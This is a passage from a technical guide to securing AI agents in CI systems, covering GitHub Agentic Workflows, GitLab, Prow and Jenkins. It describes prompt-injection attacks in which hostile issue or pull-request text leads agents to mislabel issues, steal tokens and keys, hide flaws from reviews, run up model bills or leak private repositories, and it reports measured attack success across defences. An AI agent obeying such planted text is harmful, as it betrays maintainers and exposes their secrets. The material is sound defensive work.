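No person has to approve the changes unless the maintainers arrange it. According to GitHub's own reference, outputs may publish content or even merge pull requests automatically, depending on the settings. This contradicts InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*, which reported in May 2026 that all changes are subject to approval before they take effect. Maintainers can require approval by giving the write job an environment with required reviewers. That setting also applies to the job that checks the actor's role before the agent starts, so a reviewer may have to approve one run more than once.

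### The finished TRIAGE

A project can build the same separation in an ordinary workflow file. This version completes the two jobs whose permissions were set earlier:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  choose:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
      answer: ${{ steps.model.outputs.answer }}
    steps:
      - id: model
        # sends the title and body to a model without tools
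        # and saves its reply as the output "answer"

  label:
    needs: choose
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - name: Check the answer and add the label
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          ISSUE_URL: ${{ github.event.issue.html_url }}
          ANSWER: ${{ needs.choose.outputs.answer }}
        run: |
          case "$ANSWER" in
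            bug|feature|question|documentation|other) ;;
            *) echo "The answer is not a permitted label"; exit 1 ;;
          esac
          gh issue edit "$ISSUE_URL" --add-label "$ANSWER"
```

The `case` statement compares the whole answer with the five labels. If the model returns two labels, or one label followed by an explanation, the job fails and the issue stays unsorted. The issue's address comes from the event, so the model can't choose another issue. The script doesn't print rejected answers, because GitHub Actions treats certain lines in a step's output as commands.

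In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the maintainers would open TRIAGE to strangers with `roles: all` and declare the output like this:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  report-failure-as-issue: false
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, question, documentation, other]
    target: triggering
    max: 1
    max-labels: 1
```

Limiting TRIAGE to one label takes two settings, `max`, which limits the agent's calls, and `max-labels`, which limits the labels in each call. GitHub's reference lists defaults of five calls and ten labels per call, so without these settings a misled agent could put all five labels on the issue. The specification lists a default of three calls, which is another reason to set the values explicitly.

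With `target: triggering`, the write job takes the issue number from the event and ignores any number the agent supplies. This is the default, but setting it explicitly makes a later change easier to notice. GitHub requires the write job to enforce the target because prompt instructions and tool descriptions can only make wrong requests less common.

The `report-failure-as-issue` line turns off a second, easily overlooked output. By default, the tool opens an issue when a run fails, and that issue can include a reason written by the agent. A stranger who can make TRIAGE fail could therefore make the tool open issues and have some influence over their text. With the setting off, maintainers have to look for failures in the run history.

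GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining open-source repositories, explains that the tool blocks every change the workflow doesn't declare. The one exception is that if the file declares no outputs, the compiler lets each run create one issue. Declaring `add-labels` turns that default off for TRIAGE.

The two versions may differ in their token permissions. The plain version has only `issues: write`, while the specification also lists `pull-requests: write` for adding labels, because the same output handles both issues and pull requests. TRIAGE can't use the extra permission because its target is fixed.

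### The worst outcome that remains

Suppose a stranger has full control over the model's answer. The damage then depends on what the write job does with it:

| What the write job does with the answer | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Inserts it into a shell command | The stranger's text runs as a command, with the job's token and secrets |
| Passes it as a variable to the command that adds labels | Any existing label on the stranger's issue, including one meant to start an agent |
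| Also takes the issue's number from the answer | Any existing label on any issue or pull request |
| Accepts five labels and takes the issue from the event | One wrong label on the stranger's own issue |

GitHub's old template for summarising issues had the flaw described in the first row. Passing the text as a variable fixed it there, but would not stop a labeller from naming `~fix` in its answer.

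A stranger might get the finished TRIAGE to label a feature request as a bug, perhaps so that it is read sooner. This is harmless only as long as none of the five labels starts another workflow, so the maintainers should check this again before adding a sixth.

TRIAGE doesn't need the threat-detection job because its output is one of five fixed words, which can't contain a secret or malicious code. The job would add a second model call for every issue, and false alarms could leave legitimate issues unsorted. Setting `threat-detection: false` is reasonable here, but not for a workflow that publishes text or code.

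### What FIX gains

FIX can use the same separation. Its agent edits files and runs the tests in a job with a read-only token, then outputs its changes as a patch. The write job applies the patch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request. The write token is then never in the same job as the tests or the strangers' comments, which fixes the main weakness in FIX's earlier permissions.

Fixed rules can't establish whether a code change is correct, but they can limit which files it touches. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps a list of protected files, including dependency lists, everything under `.github/`, `CODEOWNERS` and the instruction files of the agent in use. *Threat Detection* is inconsistent about what happens by default when a patch changes a protected file. According to one passage, the request fails, but according to a table, the write job opens the pull request and adds a review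 asking for changes. Maintainers should therefore set the policy explicitly. `protected-files: blocked` rejects the patch, and `fallback-to-issue` opens an issue so that a person can apply the changes.

GitHub warns that adding such a review doesn't prove that the repository requires human approval before a merge, so FIX still needs the branch rules and code owners described earlier.

### How the separation fails

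Most failures come from a write job that trusts something the agent controls.

A write job may treat free text as a checked value. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers can add their own write jobs, which receive the agent's output in a file. The tool checks that a field contains text, but a maintainer's script could still pass that text to a shell. Comparisons can also be too loose. One example in GitHub's documentation sends the agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as "safe" or "unsafe", and continues if the reply contains "safe". Because "unsafe" contains "safe", an "unsafe" verdict would also pass. The script should read the verdict as a separate field and accept only the exact word "safe". GitHub links to a fuller implementation for real use.

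Comments and issue bodies have to be free text, so the tool cleans them. According to the specification, it removes HTML comments, disables mentions of people who aren't on a list, and puts a backslash before a command at the start of the text, so an agent's comment can't begin with a working `/fix`. The cleaned text can still be false or inappropriate, and GitHub acknowledges that an agent may write something plausible but unsuitable within its limits.

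The setting `target: "*"` also lets the agent choose any issue to act on. A scheduled version of TRIAGE would need this setting because no single issue triggers the run. Letting the agent choose any issue was the flaw in Google's scheduled example. The write job can prevent this by accepting only issue numbers that a script collected before the model started. Even then, text in one issue could influence the label on another in the same batch, so one run per issue is safer. GitHub can also filter targets by label and title. `required-title-prefix` is weak protection against outsiders, since they write the titles of their own issues. `required-labels` is stronger if only trusted people can apply the label.

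A permitted comment can carry private data, as happened in GitLost, where these layers were in place. Rules about the number and format of comments don't check where the text came from, and scanners look for credentials rather than confidential prose. The specification now describes a default restriction on what private workflows may send to public places, and a workflow that turns it off won't compile in strict mode. The restriction may not help when the workflow is in a public repository, as it was in GitLost, so the agent's read access still has to be narrow. TRIAGE's output can reveal almost nothing because it is one of five labels, and its model has no private data.

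One job can still affect another if they share files or a cache. Clinejection, for example, spread through a build cache. GitHub Agentic Workflows has its own cache for an agent's notes, and under its specification each level of trust has a separate branch of that cache, so a run that read strangers' text can't write where a more trusted run reads. The server that prepares code changes holds a GitHub token and has to find the right copy of the repository in a folder where the agent can write. The agent could add a folder there disguised as another repository, so the specification has the server first check a list of checkouts that the compiler wrote. In a workflow built by hand, the write job should read the agent's output only as data and never run a script from the agent's working folder.

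Limits apply to each run, so if a stranger opens 200 issues, TRIAGE adds up to 200 labels and the project pays for 200 model calls. The labels do little harm because each is on the stranger's own issue, but an agent that replies with one comment per run would post 200 comments. A limit on the number of runs has to act before the agent starts. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* tells maintainers to check the pre-activation job's logs for such a limit if a workflow stops immediately. GitHub also describes a daily limit on AI credits that can keep an agent from starting. Both limits protect the budget but leave later issues unsorted, including legitimate ones.

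Some of the tool's outputs perform actions that other gates control: approving a waiting workflow run, starting another workflow, submitting a review or merging a pull request. The merge output cannot merge into the default branch, but a review can be an approval unless the maintainers limit it with `allowed-events: [COMMENT]`. None of these outputs belongs in a workflow that reads strangers' text without a maintainer's decision. Unrelated tasks are also better kept in separate files, because GitHub's reference describes a single write job for all built-in outputs, and that job's token needs the permissions for all of them unless the maintainers configure separate credentials.

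### Costs and objections

The agent can only request changes that somebody has defined in advance, and it can't see their results. A guide by the consultancy SSW describes a workflow that fails for this reason. The agent has to create issues and then link each one in a pull request, but the issues don't exist until the agent has finished. SSW starts a second agentic workflow for the pull requests. GitHub's specification offers a simpler solution for some cases, in which the agent uses a temporary ID and the write job replaces it with the real number. The agent still can't respond if GitHub rejects a request, and if a request fails, the write job doesn't undo the earlier ones.

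Separating the jobs also adds delay, because each job has to wait for a runner and detection adds a model call. A minute or so hardly matters when the agent is sorting issues, but it would be annoying in a conversation with a reviewer. FIX has a further wait because pull requests created this way don't start CI by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. A maintainer has to approve the tests or configure another way to start them.

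The biggest drawback is probably configuration. Maintainers have to keep two files in sync, learn which outputs are on by default and recheck the settings as the tool changes. For one labeller, the plain version may be better, since a reviewer can read all its rules in a few minutes. GitHub's tool is more useful for agents that write comments or code, because a project would otherwise have to build the text cleaning and file protection itself.

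The specification justifies this effort by comparing it with two simpler policies. Forbidding agents to make any changes leaves the work to people, and giving them broad write access accepts too much risk for the sake of convenience. The argument is convincing for TRIAGE, where a ban would have maintainers copying labels by hand from the agent's advice and a broad token would let a stranger's issue affect the whole repository. Limiting changes to five permitted labels provides nearly all the benefit with very little of the risk.

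Separating the agent from the write job is less convincing when the content of the output matters. A rule can limit an agent to one comment or one pull request, but it can't establish that the comment is accurate or the code is sound. The specification recommends monitoring and periodic review for this remaining risk. When a mistake would be hard to reverse, the write job should prepare the change and leave the final step to a person, as FIX does with its pull request.

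## The same controls in GitLab and other CI systems

Other CI systems have the same kinds of controls as GitHub Actions, but with different names and defaults. GitLab is a code-hosting service with its own CI. Prow, which Kubernetes uses, works through comments and labels on GitHub. Jenkins is an automation server that organisations run themselves and connect to a code host with plugins.

GitLab calls a workflow run a pipeline and a pull request a merge request. The file `.gitlab-ci.yml` defines a pipeline's jobs. GitLab's Developer role, which ranks below Maintainer and Owner, roughly matches GitHub's write role.

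In this table, "scripted" means that maintainers have to build the control from general features or add a plugin.

| Control | GitLab | Prow | Jenkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor check | Built in: only project members can run a fork's pipeline in the main project | Built in, but checks the pull request's author | Partly built in: the author's trust level selects the pipeline file but doesn't stop the build |
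| Label or command gate | Built in for GitLab's own agents: mention, assignment or status change. Missing: a label trigger | Built in: `/ok-to-test` | Scripted |
| Approval gate | Built in: manual jobs, and deployment approvals on paid plans | Built in before a merge: `/lgtm` and `/approve` | Built in: the `input` step pauses a pipeline |
| Token scope | Built in: the starter's access level, a short list of endpoints and an allowlist | Scripted: administrators choose each job's credentials | Scripted: pipelines use credentials that administrators store |
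| Staged write | Scripted: two jobs | Built in for test results, otherwise scripted | Scripted: two jobs |

### Runs on code from forks

On GitLab, a stranger's merge request can't start a pipeline in the project it targets. GitLab's *Merge request pipelines* explains that the pipeline runs in the stranger's fork instead, with the fork's variables. A member of the target project can then click "Run pipeline" to start another pipeline in the target project. That pipeline has the target project's variables and the member's permissions, but it still uses the fork's `.gitlab-ci.yml`.

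Someone used to GitHub could easily underestimate this risk because, unlike in a privileged GitHub run, an outside contributor writes both the code and the jobs that test it. GitLab makes a project member accept a warning before starting the pipeline, unless they use the API or the `/rebase` quick action. Starting one pipeline doesn't authorise later commits, because the contributor still can't start a pipeline in the target project.

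Maintainers can stop fork pipelines from running in the parent project by disabling the API setting `ci_allow_fork_pipelines_to_run_in_parent_project`. Existing pipelines keep their old context, even if someone reruns one of their jobs.

GitLab never gives protected variables to a fork's merge request pipeline. Within one project, a merge request pipeline gets them only if the source and target branches are both protected and the person who started it can push or merge to the target branch. If maintainers store an agent's model key as an ordinary variable, jobs from a stranger's fork can read it once a project member starts the pipeline. Protecting the key prevents this, but then the agent can't work in that pipeline. It is safer to run a review agent from the default branch, as in the earlier GitHub workflow.

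Prow checks the pull request's author rather than the actor. It trusts members of the organisation and, depending on the configuration, the repository's collaborators. Since January 2022, administrators have also been able to list GitHub Apps under `trusted_apps`, according to Prow's *Documentation*. If FIX's App were on that list, Prow would test the agent's code without anyone's approval, which is reasonable only if the test jobs hold no secrets. Entries for deleted Apps are a risk here too, because the list contains names.

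Jenkins can be set to trust pull requests from forks by everyone, no one, or only people with write or admin access, as jvt.me's *Configuring a Jenkins Multibranch Pipeline to Specify the Trust Permissions* (2021) describes. This setting only determines which `Jenkinsfile`, the file that defines the pipeline, Jenkins uses. It doesn't stop Jenkins from building an untrusted pull request. If the author isn't trusted, Jenkins takes the file from the base branch, according to CloudBees' *Why Jenkinsfile changes Are Not Reflected in PR Build*.

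A log in Jenkins' *Builds from untrusted source on Branch Indexing* shows Jenkins marking a pull request as untrusted, loading the base branch's file and still scheduling the build. The untrusted contributor can't change the pipeline's steps, but if those steps build or test the contributor's code with credentials present, the result is a pwn request. A proposal in Jenkins' issue tracker would halt such builds until someone starts them explicitly. Some of these reports date from 2018, so administrators should test their own version with an account that has no role in the repository.

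### Commands, labels and statuses

Prow marks an outsider's pull request with the label `needs-ok-to-test`. After looking at the code, an organisation member comments `/ok-to-test`, and Prow adds the label `ok-to-test` and starts the tests. Prow originally searched all the comments for the command each time. Kubernetes' *New label for trusted PR identification* (2018) proposed the `ok-to-test` label because people can see it easily and Prow can check it with fewer API requests.

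The label makes the whole pull request trusted, so Prow also tests commits that the outsider pushes later. This saves work when the tests hold no secrets. But if a job runs an agent with a model key, the approval is stale as soon as the code changes. Prow also checks for the label rather than the original comment, so administrators should check whether a label that a triager or bot adds directly has the same effect.

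GitLab's own agents run in GitLab Duo Agent Platform, where a flow is a task that one or more agents carry out. A flow can start when someone mentions or assigns its account, or when an issue's status changes. GitLab's *Triggers* page lists no event for adding a label. The closest substitute is a status such as "Ready for fix", but maintainers first need to check who can set it.

Every event trigger requires a human user, so a bot or another flow can't normally start one. This prevents the problem on GitHub where TRIAGE's label might start FIX. The one exception is that maintainers can have a trigger set a new status when its session finishes, and that status can start the next flow. GitLab recommends setting a status that starts nothing, such as "Plan ready", so that a person decides whether to continue. The new status doesn't prove that the agent succeeded, because GitLab also sets it when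 the agent finishes without doing the work.

Jenkins needs a plugin for such commands. LF Broadband's *revised github PR builder config for OMEC*, for instance, replaced a label trigger with a pull request builder plugin that accepts "ok to test" comments.

### Approving jobs and merges

GitLab's protected environments are the counterpart to GitHub environments with required reviewers. A job that deploys to a protected environment waits for all the required approvals, and maintainers can require more than one approval. Each person's approval counts once, even if they belong to several approver groups. By default, unlike on GitHub, the person who triggered the pipeline can't approve the job.

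According to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*, someone still has to start a job after it is approved, and its job token then has that person's access level. Deployment approvals require the Premium or Ultimate plan. On the Free plan, maintainers can use a manual job, which also waits for someone to start it, but the person who started the pipeline may be able to run that job too.

Prow's main approval gate comes before the merge and separates review from approval. A reviewer comments `/lgtm` ("looks good to me") after examining the code in detail. An approver comments `/approve` to accept the change into the part of the project they are responsible for. Files called `OWNERS` list the approvers for each directory, and every changed file needs approval from one of them. According to Prow's *Plugins*, one reason to use files instead of GitHub teams is that changes to teams leave no audit log.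 Once a pull request has the review and approval labels and passes its tests, Prow can merge it automatically.

Prow removes the `lgtm` label when someone pushes a new commit, so it handles stale reviews better than stale permission to test. Authors can't give `/lgtm` to their own pull requests, but one person can act as both reviewer and approver. FIX therefore has the same gap as on GitHub. The maintainer who asked for the fix could comment both `/lgtm` and `/approve`. If they were an approver for every changed file, Prow could then merge the change without a second person.

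The `/hold` command also blocks an automatic merge, but Kubernetes' *Reviewing for approvers and reviewers* says anyone can cancel it. A hold is useful as a request to wait, but it can't keep an outsider's change from merging.

### Job tokens and write credentials

GitLab gives every job a token and revokes it when the job ends. Unlike GitHub's token, it has the access level of the person who triggered the pipeline, so the same job can do more when an Owner starts it than when a Developer does. A maintainer who runs a pipeline on code from a stranger's fork gives that code the maintainer's access.

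The job token can call far fewer API endpoints than a personal access token. GitLab's *CI/CD job token* lists endpoints for reading merge requests, but none for creating them or for working with issues. It also lists endpoints for publishing packages and creating releases, which neither TRIAGE nor FIX needs. The token can't push code by default. If maintainers allow it to, its pushes don't start new pipelines.

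Each project also has an allowlist of projects and groups whose jobs may access it with a job token. By default, a project lists only itself. In GitLost, an agent read another private project. An agent with only a job token couldn't do that unless the other project had allowed it. Listing single projects is safer than listing a group, because a group's entry automatically covers projects added to it later.

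The allowlist gives less protection to public projects and to internal ones, which most signed-in users can see. Jobs from other projects can read some of the contents of these projects, including code, unless maintainers restrict the features that expose them to project members. An agent that replies in public could reveal an internal project's code.

Maintainers can also limit an allowlist entry to certain kinds of requests. This feature became generally available in version 18.3, according to GitLab's *Feedback on Granular Permissions for Job Tokens*. GitLab (2025) describes it as opt-in, so maintainers have to review their existing entries.

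These limits make a staged write harder to set up on GitLab. TRIAGE's write job can't add a label with the job token, so it needs another credential, such as a project access token. GitLab normally passes a project's variables to all jobs in a pipeline, including the agent's, so maintainers have to restrict the token's variable to an environment that only the write job uses. The agent's job can then save its answer as an artifact for the write job to check.

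In Prow, a separate component called crier reports job results, so an agent that only returns pass or fail doesn't need write access to GitHub. For other changes, administrators can write an external plugin, which Prow's documentation recommends for keeping privileged code apart from code that executes pull requests. A Jenkins project can use two jobs and give the write credential only to the second.

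### The identity of GitLab's agents

GitLab's agents normally act under a composite identity, a token that links the person who started the flow to a service account, a non-human account with the Developer role. GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* states that a request succeeds only if both the person and the service account have access. An agent therefore has only Developer rights when a Maintainer starts the flow, and only the person's own rights when their role is below Developer. GitLab introduced composite identity in version 17.8 for its integration with Amazon's coding agent (GitLab, 2025).

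The rule also limits the agent to projects that the person who starts the flow can access and that have the service account as a member. GitLab creates one service account per flow for a whole top-level group, then adds it to each project that enables the flow. Suppose a company uses FIX in a public project and a private one. When a maintainer with access to both starts FIX on a stranger's issue in the public project, the agent can also read the private one. The company can avoid this by creating a separate flow for its public projects.

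Such a run may be difficult to investigate afterward. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes audit events for the agent's REST requests, but these events don't cover GraphQL requests or Git operations, so they wouldn't show whether the agent had cloned the private project.

Scheduled runs don't use a composite identity because no person starts them. GitLab gives each schedule its own service account with the same role as the flow's account, and only that role limits what the run can do. A scheduled TRIAGE run could therefore have Developer rights, including the right to push code, while it reads issues written by strangers.

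A flow can also start as soon as someone creates an issue. GitLab's *Automate work item assignment with a "Work item created" trigger* (2026) describes a flow that assigns each new issue to the team member with the least open work. For TRIAGE, the composite identity would be safer than a schedule but might prevent the agent from doing its job, because if the stranger who opened the issue can't add labels, the agent can't either.

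Maintainers may not notice the problem at first. *DAP reviewer assignment*, an issue in GitLab's tracker, describes an agent that tries to add a reviewer without sufficient rights. GitLab discards the change but still reports success. A maintainer who finds that TRIAGE adds no labels might move it to a schedule, which would give the agent much more access than it needs. A scripted write job that accepts only the five labels would be better.

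Agents from other companies might not use the composite identity. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, Cursor's cloud agents use a separate bot token for each project on gitlab.com. Each token is limited to one project, but its rights don't depend on who asked for the work.

### FIX on GitLab

To set up FIX, a maintainer enables a code-writing flow and creates a trigger for mentions. A Developer reads a stranger's bug report and mentions the flow's service account in a comment. GitLab starts the flow on a runner with a composite identity made from the Developer and the service account. The agent fetches the issue, edits the code, pushes a branch and opens a merge request.

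The actor's own rights matter most when the wrong person manages to start the agent:

| Who starts FIX | GitHub, with the job token set up earlier | GitLab, with a composite identity |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger, because the actor check is missing or faulty | Can push a branch and open a pull request | Can do no more than the stranger could |
| Someone with the write or Developer role | The same | Has Developer rights |
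| An admin or Owner | The same | Has Developer rights |

On GitHub, only the actor check keeps a stranger from using FIX's token. On GitLab, a stranger who got past the check would start an agent that couldn't push to the project. Maintainers should still keep the check, because each run costs money and the agent might reveal something on the runner that the stranger can't normally see.

The composite identity protects much less against prompt injection. When a Developer starts FIX, the agent has that person's rights up to the Developer role, even though a stranger wrote the bug report. Instructions in the report could make the agent misuse those rights. The configuration-file attacks by Isbarov and colleagues also worked on GitLab. The risk is smaller if the person who starts FIX has access to few other projects, but someone still has to review the resulting code.

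GitLab handles that review better than FIX's GitHub setup because it lists the person who requested the fix as the merge request's author, and by default authors can't approve their own merge requests. A single required approval must therefore come from someone else, while FIX needs two required approvals on GitHub for the same protection. GitLab also records the requester as the committer of commits the agent pushes with Git, so an optional rule against approval by committers applies to them too. A scheduled run has no requester, so its service account is the author, and the person who set up the schedule may be able to approve the change.

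FIX's maintainers still have to control which text the agent reads. A mention passes the Developer's comment to the flow, but the agent fetches the issue separately, so it can still read the stranger's later edits. The Developer can restate the whole task in the comment, as on GitHub, but the flow would still depend on an instruction telling the agent to keep to that comment. So the reviewer should compare the merge request with the comment rather than with the issue.

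## Testing the gates and measuring their effect

A workflow file shows which controls the maintainers intended, but whether they work also depends on the repository's settings, the version of the agent's action and how GitHub handles each event. Maintainers should therefore test every gate before relying on it. A gate that applies a fixed rule needs only one test per case, but measuring how well a model resists misleading text takes many runs.

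### Trying each trigger from four accounts

The tests belong in a separate public repository with the same workflow files, labels, issue templates and rules as the real one. It should hold dummy secrets and a model key with a low spending limit, because a failed test may expose anything the run can access. Branch rules and required reviewers aren't stored in the workflow files, so someone has to recreate them and then compare them with the real repository's settings. Isbarov and colleagues created a new repository for every GitInject run, which also kept leftovers from one test out of the next.

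Four accounts cover the main ways in which an actor check can fail:

- An outsider who has no role in the repository and has never had a commit merged there.
- A triager, who can apply labels but can't push code.
- A newly registered GitHub App that nobody has installed on the test repository.
- A maintainer with the write role. An administrator is a poor substitute, because administrators can bypass some rules.

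The App is on the list because claude-code-action once trusted unknown Apps. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* attributes that trust to an assumption that administrators had installed the Apps. The triager is on the list because Jha found a flaw in the same action's time cutoff.

Each account then tries each trigger. For TRIAGE and the two versions of FIX, the results should be as follows:

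| Action | Outsider | Triager | Unknown App | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an issue | TRIAGE adds one label | The same | The same, unless TRIAGE refuses bots | The same |
| Comments `/fix` | No agent starts | No agent starts | No agent starts | FIX starts |
| Adds the label `~fix` | GitHub refuses the label | The check stops the run | GitHub refuses the label | FIX starts |

The outsider should also open an issue from each template, in case one of them adds `~fix`. A maintainer should re-run a job that the check has rejected, to confirm that the check rejects it again.

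For each attempt, the tester records three things:

- Whether the agent started. The list of runs doesn't show this reliably, since a run marked as failed may have failed after the agent finished. The tester has to open the run and look at the agent's step.
- What it read. The tester can put a different nonsense word in the issue's title, its visible text, a hidden comment and each reply, then search for these words in the saved request and the agent's log. Every word found there reveals one path to the model.
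- Which rights it held. GitHub lists the job token's permissions in the "Set up job" section of the log. The tester adds any secrets and tools that the workflow gave the agent.

To test FIX's time cutoff, the tester can add a two-minute pause to the test copy before the step that saves the discussion. During the pause, the outsider edits the issue and posts a reply, and the triager posts a reply too. None of the new text should reach the agent.

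Testing only from the owner's account gives misleading results. A maintainer's `/fix` starts the agent whether or not the workflow has a check, so it doesn't test the gate. An attack that works from the owner's account may also be impossible for an outsider, as in the case where GitHub never started the workflow for a fork.

Simulations are no substitute for these runs. In the comparison by Isbarov and colleagues, two benchmarks predicted failure in all 69 cases. They missed every successful attack but still agreed with GitHub in 79.7% of cases, because most attacks failed there. AgentDojo, the only benchmark that detected any successful attacks, agreed in only 73.9% of cases, because it also predicted success for eight attacks that failed on GitHub.

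### Testing whether restrictions take effect

A restriction can be present in the settings and have no effect. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI ignored its detailed list of permitted commands in `--yolo` mode. According to Google's advisory in the OSV database, the agent could run any command even if the list permitted only `echo`. Google had recommended strict lists for workflows that sort issues filed by strangers, so a maintainer could have followed its advice and still had no protection.

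The same advisory covers a second flaw. In CI, the tool automatically trusted the folder it worked in, including any settings that an outsider's pull request had put there. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Google's action fetches the latest version by default, but a project that sets `gemini_cli_version` has to upgrade.

A maintainer can test a list of permitted commands by using the workflow's own prompt to tell the agent to run a command the list omits, such as `date`. The model is unlikely to refuse an instruction from its operator, so the result depends on the restriction. If the request came from a stranger's issue, the model might not act on it, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the restriction worked. The log should show that the agent tried the command and the tool blocked it. Similar requests can test whether the agent can contact an outside address or read a second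 repository that holds only test data.

The test also needs a request that should succeed, because a gate that blocks everyone passes every negative test. Google warns that some workflows may fail silently after the fix if their lists don't fit the task. The advisory describes separate approaches for trusted and untrusted input, but both set the same variable to trust the workspace. An auditor therefore can't tell from that variable in a workflow file whether anyone hardened the workflow first.

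Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes related findings from July 2026. Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested agents in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the companies' default settings. He found the flaws in the software around the model, where one component relied on an earlier component's decision without checking whether it still applied. For example, a command might be safe to run while its output was unsafe to publish.

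Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported that Novee presented research by Meged, who builds automated security-testing tools for the company, at the Black Hat security conference in August. Anthropic patched his findings over several rounds, and he says he learned from each patch where to look next. In OpenAI's Codex, the weak point was a workspace shared by several stages, where a later stage trusted what an earlier one had written. The article relies mainly on Meged and gives no success rates, but Google's advisory credits him by name, which supports the part of his account about Google.

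Meged advises teams to trace everything the agent produces or can influence to any later stage that has different privileges. TRIAGE has one such path, from the model's answer to the job that adds the label. FIX has several, because its patch passes through the write job, the project's tests and eventually a release. A simple test is to have the agent's job leave a harmless file containing a marker word in its working folder and in the build cache. The tester then runs the write job and the release workflow in the test copy and checks that the word appears in neither.

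A maintainer can test the write jobs without a model. In the test copy, the maintainer replaces TRIAGE's model step with one that returns a fixed answer, which simulates a stranger who fully controls the model. The answer `bug` should produce a label, while `~fix`, two labels together or an empty answer should make the job fail. For FIX, the maintainer can submit two prepared patches, one that changes an ordinary source file and one that changes a file under `.github/`.

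### Nine attacks against eight configurations

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how well common defences protect an agent that reviews pull requests automatically. They used five harmless review tasks to see whether the agent remained useful, and nine attacks to see which ones still succeeded. They ran each task and attack five times in every configuration.

| Configuration | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
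|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All nine |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, inflated costs |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, inflated costs |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and a misleading review through the pull request's text, inflated costs |
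| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All nine |
| Cheap stack: saved credentials off, tools restricted, Markdown removed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A misleading review through the pull request's text, inflated costs |
| Full stack: the cheap stack and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

The suite contains only attacks that had succeeded in at least one workflow, so the 9 of 9 in the first row doesn't mean that every attack works on an undefended agent. Of the 23 attack and workflow pairs the team tried on GitHub, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

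Turning off `persist-credentials` was the only change that reduced successful attacks without making any harmless task fail. Three of the attacks targeted the copy of the job token that this setting saves. Turning it off does not protect the Gemini key, which the attack took from the agent's process.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped every credential theft, because those attacks needed shell commands. It didn't prevent misleading reviews, because the agent needs no tool to leave a flaw out of its review. The restriction also broke one harmless task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files broke one harmless task too, but the cheap stack, which includes both changes, still completed four. This suggests that both changes break the same task.

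The attack counts depend heavily on how the team built the suite. Six of the nine attacks use a configuration file, and these six are two ideas, stealing a credential and hiding a flaw, each adapted to Claude, Codex and Gemini. Removing Markdown files stops all six, which makes it look better than restricting tools. If each idea counted once, the suite would have five kinds of attack, and either defence would leave three. A project that runs only one agent can learn more from which attacks remain than from the totals.

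The author filter lets the agent run only on pull requests from trusted people. All nine attacks came from outside that group, so a working filter was bound to block them all. It would not stop a harmful configuration file that somebody had already merged. It would also do little to protect a workflow like FIX, where a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text.

The filter probably blocks a larger share of harmless pull requests than the table suggests. It rejects every outsider, so at least four of the five harmless pull requests must have come from accounts it accepts. If a project wants an agent specifically to review outsiders' contributions, the filter would block every one of those reviews.

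Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still succeeded under this setting, because they aimed to disclose a credential, hide a flaw or run up a bill, none of which requires a merge. The setting is useful because it prevents an agent from merging a change it has misjudged, but the suite contained no attack of that kind. A person who relies on the agent's review can still merge a flaw that the agent overlooked.

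The table has no measurements for the `~review` workflow described earlier. The six configuration-file attacks depend on checking out the outsider's branch, which that workflow never does. Its agent can still review documentation.

The table also doesn't cover workflows that start from issues, such as TRIAGE and FIX. The team left out its two attacks through issue text because the defences tested here apply only to pull requests. One of them succeeded in all five runs against a Cline workflow using GPT-4o mini, which anyone could start with a comment. The agent published a list of the owner's private repositories. The same attack failed in every run against the Claude and Gemini workflows. Isbarov and colleagues recommend restricting who can start the Cline agent, which is the same kind of check that FIX has.

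### What five runs can show

At 95% confidence, an attack that fails in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, and one that succeeds in all five could have a true rate as low as 56.6%. The results are good evidence of large differences between configurations, but they can't show that a defence is nearly perfect.

The Wilson score method used for these intervals also gives the number of runs needed for a stronger claim. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper limit on its success rate is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). With five runs, this is 43%. Bringing the limit below 10% takes 35 runs without a success, below 5% takes 73, and below 1% takes 381.

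Even a low attack success rate gives limited protection if a stranger can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 64%. Attackers can also change their wording between attempts, so testing one text many times doesn't measure the risk from a different one.

The permission lookup in FIX doesn't have this problem, because it never reads the stranger's text. One attempt from each kind of account is enough to show how the lookup handles it, as long as the tester tries again after any change to the workflow or its settings. A project with little time should therefore test its gates before its model.

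### What a hostile pull request costs

One of the nine attacks tries only to make the project spend money on the model. It fills the pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the agent to write a very long answer. Isbarov and colleagues based their cost estimate on Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A token here is a piece of text, often part of a word.

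| Part of the cost | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the description once | 22,100 | $0.11 |
| Writing an answer of the maximum length | 32,000 | $0.80 |
| Sending the conversation again on later turns | About 40,000 | $0.20 |
| Total for one pull request | | $1.11 |

The third row is the difference between the cost of a single turn and the cost the team observed. Claude-code-action resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so the project pays for the long description more than once.

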